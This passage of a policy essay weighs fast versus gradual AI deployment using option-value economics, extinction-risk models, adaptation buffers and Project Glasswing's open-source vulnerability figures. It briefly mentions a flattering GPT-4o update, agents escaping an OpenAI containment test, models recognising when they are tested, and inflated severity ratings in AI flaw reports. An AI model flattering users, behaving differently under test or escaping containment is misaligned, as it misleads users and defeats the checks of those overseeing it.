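This kind of forgetting is slow, and it protects less against knowledge stored as a complete file, because a computer virus or a design that a machine can produce automatically takes little practical skill to use. AI may weaken the protection further if it can guide a beginner through steps that once required an experienced colleague.

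The same permanence makes good discoveries valuable. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and biologists could keep using them even if the company deleted AlphaFold.

### What keeps the way back open

Reversing a deployment depends most on whether somebody controls every copy. OpenAI could correct the April update for all its users because the model ran on its own machines. Even with that control, a developer that stops an agent may need other people's help to undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails or paying bills.

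Removing a system causes more disruption and meets more resistance when more people depend on it. A company can reduce both by warning users early and helping them switch to an alternative. Dependence across a whole economy would be much harder to undo, and some writers fear it could gradually leave people with little influence over their own institutions.

Undoing a deployment also requires a fallback, such as an earlier model, a paper procedure or staff who remember how to do the work. Developers now retire models sooner than they used to. OpenAI will remove the last standard versions of GPT-4o from its API about 32 months after the model's launch, but it will remove GPT-5 after only 16. A hospital that spent the first year after GPT-5's launch checking the model would have four months left to use it. If the hospital then found a fault in the replacement, it might be unable to return to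 GPT-5 unless it had paid OpenAI for continued access, which the company sometimes offers.

A plan to undo a deployment may also fail the first time someone tries it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to show that they have used or tested their power to stop a system in front of independent observers, or to admit that they have not. They call an untested power "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's attempt to contain its agents in July 2026 failed about a day after the company restarted the tests. A rehearsal with outside observers might have exposed the weakness while the agents were still cut off from the internet. A hospital could rehearse by working without its AI system for a day, which would show whether staff still know the old procedure and how many patients they can treat that way.

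Fast deployment does little to make a system harder to undo when all these conditions hold, as they largely did for the April update. It does more when the old way of working disappears before anyone discovers the fault. Suppose a tax authority has 1,000 experienced caseworkers and would need 500 to process returns by hand. It introduces an AI system with a fault that takes three years to show. In offices that use the system, 30% of the remaining caseworkers leave each year and nobody replaces them. If every office switches at once, about 340 caseworkers are left when the fault appears, too few to return to processing by hand. If a tenth of the offices switch each year, about 850 are left, which is enough.

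The AI system, the fault and the time to discover it are the same in both cases. With the gradual introduction, the authority can return to manual work at once. With the fast introduction, it first has to train at least 160 people, while a system it knows is faulty goes on assessing everyone's taxes. The authority may also find the fault sooner with the gradual introduction, because it can compare offices that use the system with offices that don't.

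## Whether to wait when harm may be permanent

Introducing an AI system gradually makes it easier to undo but delays its benefits. Economists worked out how to weigh this tradeoff in the 1970s, in a debate about developing wild land. A developer who leaves a valley empty can still build there later, but it is hard to restore the wilderness after building.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how much of a natural area people should develop now if they will know more about its value later. If they wait, they can use that knowledge to decide whether to build, but it comes too late if they have already built. Waiting therefore has a value that a cost-benefit calculation misses if it only compares building now with never building. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value", the value of the information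 people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who cares only about the average outcome should sometimes wait. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result, also in 1974.

Suppose an AI system yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it has a hidden fault, in which case it yields −8 in the second period instead of 1. If the harm is permanent, deploying the system now is worth

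$$1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-8) = 0.2$$

Deploying the system now is better than never using it, so by the ordinary calculation, people should deploy it. But if they wait one period and learn whether the fault exists, they lose the first period's benefit and use the system only if it is sound, which is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

The answer changes if people can switch off a faulty system before it does any damage. In that case, deploying now is worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. The answer also changes if nobody can find the fault without using the system. People would then learn nothing by waiting, and deploying in the second period would be worth 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8. They would never deploy, so waiting is worth 0.

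| | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, and time reveals the fault | **0.2** | **0.8** |
| People can switch it off, and time reveals the fault | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Permanent harm, and only use reveals the fault | 0.2 | 0 |
| People can switch it off, and only use reveals the fault | 1.8 | 0 |

Waiting is better only when the harm is permanent and information arrives without deployment. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land.

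Even then, option value changes the decision only for a limited range of risks. With a loss of 8, that range is a 12.5% to 22% chance of a fault. Below it, people should deploy at once because the expected loss is smaller than one period's benefit. Above it, immediate deployment already fails the ordinary calculation.

### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) applied similar reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

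In the model, every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. Suppose they begin with a 20% fear of one, and that a disaster, if it is coming at all, takes ten years on average to appear. After ten quiet years, the probability has fallen to about 8%. A sector should adopt the technology once

$$\text{extra output now} > \mu \lambda \eta \times \text{total loss if a disaster leaves the sector stuck}$$

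where *μ* is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The least dangerous sectors therefore go first. Adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up only when people are fairly sure that the technology is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly, at least after an initial period. Misuse does more harm when the technology is more capable, so rapid improvement raises the possible loss. It also means that delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit, because most of the benefit comes in later years, when the technology will be far better. If the technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, the best rate of adoption falls almost to zero.

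Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. In the two-period example, a company that bore half the loss would value immediate deployment at 1.0 and waiting at 0.8, so it would deploy although society would do better to wait. Companies may also adopt the technology first in the wrong sectors. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media firms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector could correct this. If governments cannot set such taxes, they could still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

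These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the typical household lives forever, so nobody dies waiting for a cure. The second is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the second as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which a company can test for in a laboratory, but less so for the effect of chatbots on schools.

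### If only use reveals the danger

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reverses the second assumption. In its two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so people learn nothing if no one adopts it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives Gans's examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use: the costs of misinformation, disruption to education, and the replacement of workers.

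Gans finds that if people can reverse adoption, they should either adopt AI everywhere at once or not at all. Suppose AI yields a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, does damage of 4 per period, and that the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Someone who ignored learning would reject AI if the chance of harm were above 25%. With learning, full adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%, because people can stop if they find damage and continue if they don't.

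Gans also finds a reason for caution if adoption is permanent. His equations imply that when AI's benefit exactly equals its expected damage, the best first step is to adopt it at half scale, which is enough to learn something without committing the whole economy.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly because people used them on a large scale, recorded what went wrong and fixed it. A reader replied that if people adapt to a technology by living with it, faster progress gives them less time to adapt. All four examples also involve accidents that killed a limited number of people and left everyone else able to learn from them.

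Using a technology doesn't guarantee that people learn about its harms, either. In a guest feature for Business and Finance, Gans mentions Thomas Midgley Jr., who invented the lead additive for petrol and Freon, an ozone-destroying gas. Gans's model assumes people detect harm within one period and stop at once, so it leaves out delays like the half-century it took to deal with leaded petrol.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until they have shown that it will do no harm. Often people can only show that something is harmless by trying it, so the rule prevents them from discovering dangers as well as benefits. He thought that societies should rely more on resilience, the ability to cope with surprises, and that they become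 more resilient as they grow richer. The philosopher Robert Goodin had objected, in the case of nuclear power, that trial and error makes sense only if the errors will be small. Wildavsky answered that people discover hidden dangers and learn to deal with them through many small trials.

That answer assumes someone can keep the trial small. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion. They learned of this mistake from the trial, but they had already relied on it when choosing the trial's location and safety precautions.

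OpenAI has long argued that gradual release lets society learn while the stakes are still low. In 2019 it published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, while it watched for misuse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that releasing steadily more capable systems gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. He added that OpenAI would change this approach if the dangers of release outweighed the benefits.

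Small trials can be very valuable. Suppose again that a faulty system does permanent harm and that only use reveals the fault. If a tenth of users try it first, and this reliably exposes a fault, the plan is worth

$$0.1 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-0.8) = 0.74$$

compared with 0.2 for deploying to everyone at once. But the calculation makes two assumptions, and either can fail:

- **A small trial may miss the fault.** This happened with OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. If the chance of finding a fault is only as large as the share of users in the trial, as in Gans's model, the best first release covers about 81% of users and the plan is worth only 0.26.
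- **A small trial may do the full damage.** If a single faulty copy could cause the whole loss of 8, for example by starting a pandemic, a trial with a tenth of users would be worth −0.7. It would then be better never to use the system at all.

Gradual release suits harms that grow with the number of users and show up early, such as bad advice or mistakes in tax assessments. It protects much less against an AI system that could escape control during the rollout.

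### Wealth, longer lives and extinction

Waiting means giving up a period's benefit. If that benefit includes medical treatments, people may die without them, and those losses are also permanent. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for what AI might bring. He begins with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He stresses that he made up the risk figures for illustration.

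Economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. In Jones's model, people should keep using AI until that value reaches ten times yearly consumption, the ratio of 10% growth to 1% risk. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they grow richer.

If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead levels off towards a maximum, as economists often assume, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all in either case, because the ratio of the growth rate to the yearly risk is then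 five, and a year of life is already worth six times a year's consumption.

In a second version of the model, the risk is a single gamble at the start. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting under two assumptions about how fast wellbeing levels off (relative risk aversion of 2 or 3).

| What AI brings if people survive | Levels off more slowly (2) | Levels off faster (3) |
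|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited wealth at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

The case for taking large risks with AI rests mainly on medicine. Even unlimited wealth would justify little extra risk, because rich people gain little from more money. Halving the death rate would justify much more, because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way and directly offset the risk of an early death.

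Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, because nobody is left to recover. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) added this possibility in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* and corrected an error in the code in August 2025. In the corrected version, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

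### People who die while others wait

According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. The essay's estimate of the lives lost over ten years is nearly a billion. At the current rate of about 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, the total would be about 620 million, while cutting the risk by one point would save 80 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation. The essay's conclusion still holds on these numbers, as long as future generations don't count.

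But this comparison assumes that AI would have prevented every one of those deaths. If it would have prevented a tenth of them, the delay would lead to 62 million deaths and prevent 80 million in expectation. A tenth may be too high for the first decade, since new drugs take years to reach patients. The more slowly AI spreads through medicine, the fewer deaths a short delay would cause.

Given his earlier work on existential risk, Nick Bostrom surprised many readers with the most detailed version of the case against long delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He makes these assumptions:

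- Only the interests of people who are alive now count.
- Without superintelligence, they will live for another 40 years on average.
- If it goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 more years.
- If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

In the simplest version, people must choose between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. If the probability of disaster is *x*, launching lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. That limit depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 remaining years instead, the limit would be 33%.

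Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. A year's wait raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But about 2.5% of people die during the year, so waiting barely breaks even, and the best delay is only about eight months. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong gives results for many other cases, including these:

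| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

When safety research makes little progress, waiting usually reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. When progress is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate and the starting risk is high.

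The results depend on how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom also tries discounting future years of life by 3% a year, which makes centuries of extra life worth much less. With this discount, if the starting risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

Bostrom suggests developing the capability quickly, then pausing before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can study it instead of guessing what it will be like. On that assumption, the best pause is usually between a few months and a few years. In one of his scenarios, safety tests during the pause lengthen the average wait from 1.5 to 3.0 years and cut the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, good test results allow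 a launch two years sooner. This is an example of option value, since the tests are useful only because people can still decide not to launch. Bostrom also fears that the pause itself could become irreversible if a temporary ban turned into a permanent one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects strongly to leaving out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that even people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that most would refuse a large risk of extinction for a chance to live a thousand years. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A company that launched it would be deciding for everyone, unlike a heart patient who decides for himself whether to have an operation.

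Commenters on LessWrong raised further objections to *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. One agreed with the researcher Jan Kulveit that people want their children to survive, a preference left out when counting only each person's own years of life. Another suggested that a small group might use superintelligence to enslave everyone else, an outcome worse than death that the model omits. A third asked why Bostrom had not given more weight to medical research that could extend life without superintelligence.

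Bostrom replied that he does not believe only existing people count, and that he was working out what one part of a more complex morality implies. He also argued that governments in practice give far more weight to living citizens than to distant generations. He agreed that medical progress in extending life by other means would justify a longer wait.

How long to wait depends heavily on how much future people count. Suppose that only humanity's survival mattered, and that other catastrophes had a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. If the risk from AI again started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, the best wait would be about 29 years instead of eight months. Individual deaths would no longer count against waiting, only the small yearly risk from other catastrophes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the same two dangers, AI and other catastrophes, and finds that accepting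 a risk of a few percent from AI can still be rational for humanity. It also finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk than that, which is worrying if a few such people control the launch.

Bostrom is right that delay harms people, and his argument for pausing late instead of early doesn't depend on ignoring future generations. The 97% figure depends both on ignoring them and on a medical revolution that isn't guaranteed.

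### What would settle the question

People who disagree about future generations may never agree on how long to wait for superintelligence. For most other AI systems, the decision depends more on facts, starting with how much people can learn without deploying them. In the two-period example with permanent harm, waiting is worth 0.64 if tests catch nine faults in ten, but nothing if they catch only half. Laboratory tests can measure whether a model can find security flaws or help someone make a weapon, but they are much worse at predicting how a chatbot will affect schools after five years.

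The information gained by waiting often comes from someone else's deployment. Frances Kelsey's delay over thalidomide worked because doctors in Europe were already prescribing the drug. If every country had waited, the birth defects might have remained unknown until someone used it. A country can similarly learn from AI systems that other countries deploy first, provided that the damage does not spread across borders.

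The decision also depends on whether people can contain a deployment, which is far easier if the model runs on its developer's own computers than if its weights are public. Containment must be more reliable when the worst case is larger. If the fault becomes apparent over time and the loss is 8, deploying now is better than waiting as long as the chance of failing to switch the system off in time is below 62.5%. If the loss is 1,000, that chance must be below 0.5%.

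Developers rarely know any of these numbers well, and the worst case is the hardest to estimate. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, badly underestimated the bomb's yield. If a system might cause extinction, people would have to rely on what they learned before deploying it, because nobody would be left to learn from the result. Tests would then matter most, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

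## Whether society's capacity to respond is growing or shrinking

How long people should wait before using a risky AI system depends partly on how quickly they could respond if it went wrong. The third premise of the case for alarm is that they cannot build this capacity fast enough. AI can strengthen or weaken it, since the same model can help a hospital find a security flaw in its network and help a criminal exploit that flaw.

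### Building protection first

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", in which investors and researchers speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and encryption. He agreed with enthusiasts for fast progress that technology has mostly made life better, but he thought its direction matters as much as its speed, because some technologies, such as missiles, mainly make it easier to attack. If offices and schools have clean indoor air before AI can help a novice make a virus, that AI will do less harm. Buterin also preferred defences that work without a central authority, because a government strong enough to protect everyone can also oppress them.

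*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability, taking the capability and its spread as given. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding staff contact details (avoidance). It can make the attempt less likely to succeed by requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files (defence). It can also limit the damage from a theft by keeping some misleading documents among the real ones (remedy).

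The argument for adaptation rests largely on falling costs. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. As a capability becomes cheaper, a government that wants to control it has to supervise ever smaller developers, but a defence works no matter who built the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument to publishing models and bases the decision on how much harm society can absorb at the time, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year may be safe enough next year. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a separate branch of safety research because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough.

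Von Neumann's objection that useful and dangerous techniques are often the same applies here too. A program that finds flaws in software is defensive only if the software's owners use it and fix the flaws it finds before attackers use it.

### The adaptation buffer

Developers usually keep their best models on their own computers, and open equivalents follow months or years later. In the meantime, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls this time to prepare an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

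Toner thinks governments can restrict who builds the most advanced models, because building one takes an enormous computing cluster. But any given ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, becomes cheaper every year, so governments can only delay its spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that even nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and some military force, and that it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Toner asks readers to imagine bombs needing less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil.

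Defenders can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by recognising a dangerous ability earlier. They then have to use that time, for example to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or prepare power companies for attacks. Toner doubts this would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years, and she does not offer it as an answer to AI systems that escape human control.

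In cybersecurity, society has less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed by four months on short tasks and almost seven on simulated attacks against whole networks, though the institute had fewer tests of the network attacks. Open models were also much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, while the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

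With the same gap, open equivalents of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would have arrived between August and November. UK AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was still well behind the frontier.

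Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, objects that restricting a model may delay defenders more than attackers. An intelligence agency or a rich criminal gang can steal the model, train an imitation on its answers or buy access through a middleman, but a volunteer software maintainer usually can't. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers get an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years.

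Giving selected defenders the model early helps only if they finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If the waiting times are random and follow the exponential distribution, as Commey assumes, the probability of this is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda)\tau}\right)$$

where *μ* is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *λ* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. With Commey's baseline *λ* of 0.95, a six-month head start and defenders who need six months on average, the probability is 52%. Doubling the head start raises it to 64%, but halving the time defenders need raises it to 74%. On these numbers, quicker installation is worth more than a longer delay.

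Commey does not conclude that companies should publish dangerous models. Publication would be irreversible and would help unskilled attackers, who have no other way to get such models.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview from April 2026, is the best public test of whether people use such a buffer well. Companies that could change their own code fixed many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

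Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, as quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
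| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of Anthropic's reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports came in. These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because Anthropic misses some patches and some reports are wrong or trivial.

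VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. The German technology site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traces the difference to a label in Anthropic's records. The 217 are findings with the status "fixed", while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered Anthropic. VulnCheck's complaint about quality is better supported. In an analysis VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, and maintainers agreed for only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

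The people who have to read security reports are running out of time. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The OpenJS Foundation, which handles security reports for many JavaScript projects, paused this work from 17 September to 6 October so that its mostly unpaid volunteers could rest. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency came up during the break. The foundation published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far, even though it worked for little more than half the month.

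Anthropic has the same shortage of reviewers. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. KIberblick runs a much smaller scanning service, which checks every finding and attaches a proof before reporting it. It says it has reported 120 flaws and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and the site is promoting its own product, but a maintainer with one free evening can do more with three proven flaws than with thirty possible ones.

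Attackers can use the same tools. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) relays Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public hints about a flaw into a working attack. A patch is one such hint, so users now have less time to install it.

So far there is little sign of a wave of such attacks. VulnCheck knows of only two flaws that attackers have used among the 442 catalogued flaws Anthropic is credited with finding. Its researcher Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that far more flaws were reported in the first half of 2026, but the number attackers exploited was not growing year over year. These counts include only attacks that somebody noticed and mostly cover a period when open-weight models were still well behind Mythos Preview. The buffer has probably prevented some harm, but many defenders of open-source software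 have not yet used it to fix the flaws the AI found.

### What AI can and cannot speed up

If AI speeds up only the early steps of a response, work piles up at the later ones. A maintainer who receives seven times as many reports may take longer than before to reach the dangerous one. Each of the five steps includes some work that AI can shorten and some that it can't easily.

| Step | AI can help people | What still takes time |
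|---|---|---|
| Detect | Search code, records and scans | Harms that take years to appear |
| Understand | Read evidence and test explanations | Checking the AI's findings, and long studies |
| Decide | Draft and compare options | Negotiation and consent |
| Act | Write software fixes | Training people and building things |
| Take effect | Send out updates and instructions | Trust, and physical or biological recovery |

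Covid-19 vaccines show how little time a faster early step can save. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time between, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. AI can also help to recruit volunteers and analyse results, but a trial still has to run until enough people have fallen ill to show whether the vaccine works. People also have to trust a vaccine enough to take it, and many refused the Covid-19 vaccines.

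Drafting is a small part of making law. The European Commission had a full draft of the AI Act at the start of the 39 months the law took, and most of that time went to negotiation. A government could use AI to save most of that time only by giving up much of the consent that negotiation secures. The United Arab Emirates, which has no elected parliament that can block a bill, announced in April 2025 that AI would help write and revise its laws, and expected this to make the process 70% faster.

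AI may help people reach agreement, though. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had an AI system write statements that everyone in a divided group might accept. Participants preferred these to a human mediator's statements 56% of the time. The participants had less at stake than legislators or companies do, and they still had to read the statements and decide what they thought.

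People can start the slow steps earlier even where they cannot shorten them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe* proposes that the EU test its institutions against a scenario in which AI becomes able to do half of all knowledge work within three to five years, rather than the commonly assumed 20 to 25. Officials would check whether unemployment offices and retraining programmes could cope with simultaneous layoffs in finance, administration and professional services. A government that learns of a shortage three years ahead has time to train teachers, although the test would not by itself shorten the retraining queues in Levy Yeyati's simulation.

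### The ingenuity gap

The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued in *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000) that societies may need good ideas faster than they can produce them. By ingenuity he meant practical ideas for solving both technical problems and social ones, such as how to run a court or share water. Denser populations, faster technology and more closely connected systems increase the ingenuity a society needs. The supply does not rise automatically, because research takes time, people can absorb only so much complexity, and powerful groups block reforms that would cost them money. Homer-Dixon thought social ingenuity was more basic than technical ingenuity, since inventors depend on working schools, markets and laws.

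Economists can reply, as they did to *The Limits to Growth*, that people can profit by relieving scarcity, though this incentive again works best for things people can sell. Another problem with Homer-Dixon's argument is that nobody can count the ideas a society needs, and a gap that people recognise only after a failure is of little use for prediction.

AI adds to the supply of technical ideas, which Homer-Dixon could not have counted on in 2000. Glasswing still fits his distinction between technical and social ingenuity. AI found thousands of flaws, but the software industry has not yet worked out who should pay and organise the people who fix them.

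### Absorbing technological shocks

Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society's capacity to respond has been falling for decades. In their account, every new technology brings a shock, because people discover its destructive uses before its constructive ones. Laws, customs and treaties then gradually absorb the shock. Nuclear technology began with Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 80 years since, and nuclear power now causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than most other sources. Gabe and Shimi think this process is failing, partly because new technologies arrive faster and partly because institutions have become weaker and more rigid.

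Society has more technologies to absorb at once when new ones arrive faster and when its institutions weaken, and the two effects multiply. If society takes 20 years to absorb a technology and a new one arrives every ten years, it is dealing with two at a time on average. If one arrives every four years, it is dealing with five. If weaker institutions also need 30 years instead of 20, it is dealing with seven or eight.

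Gabe and Shimi attribute the early harm to physics, since breaking an egg is easier than making one. Encryption is an exception, because a phone can encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, but good encryption can be practically impossible to break. Nuclear weapons came before nuclear power at least partly because governments were paying for research to win a war. The long nuclear peace may also owe something to luck. If so, institutions handled nuclear weapons less well than the essay suggests.

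The claim that institutions have weakened is harder to accept than the claim that technology has sped up. Institutions were already slow a century ago, when they began responding to leaded petrol. Some recent responses have been much faster, such as the Covid-19 vaccines and the EU's ban on apps that make fake nudes. These examples do not prove that institutions have improved, but they make it hard to believe that institutions once dealt with technology reliably. Institutions could be as good as ever and still fall behind if shocks come more often.

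Experts are divided on people's ability to cope. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports on a survey by Elon University, which invited more than 4,000 experts between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 386 answered at least one question. The sample was not random, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, so the results describe only the respondents.

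Of the respondents, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger part in daily life and key social systems within ten years. Asked how resilient people would be to such change, 45% answered "a little" or "not at all", and about half answered somewhat or very resilient. Many wrote that most people would accept AI's influence passively and so feel no need for resilience. Respondents were most worried about people losing control over their own choices. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, disagreed and predicted that the change would be humanity's "finest moment".

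### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose the power to make institutions respond at all. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A strike or a mass refusal to obey orders therefore hurts those in charge. If AI can do nearly all of this work more cheaply, institutions can ignore people's complaints with much less harm to themselves.

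This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each company replaces staff because its competitors do, and each government uses AI because it is cheaper and faster. Changes in one area then reinforce those in another, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers. In such a society, even if AI made the detection and analysis of problems excellent, the people harmed might have no way to force a decision.

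The main objection is that people have power for reasons other than their labour. Most pensioners do not work, yet politicians court them because they vote. If people still owned the AI companies' shares and elected the government, they could tax the profits and live well. Oil wealth has not made Norway a dictatorship, although Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Critics also expect that AI systems that faithfully serve their users could help ordinary people follow politics, organise and bargain, and so make institutions more responsive.

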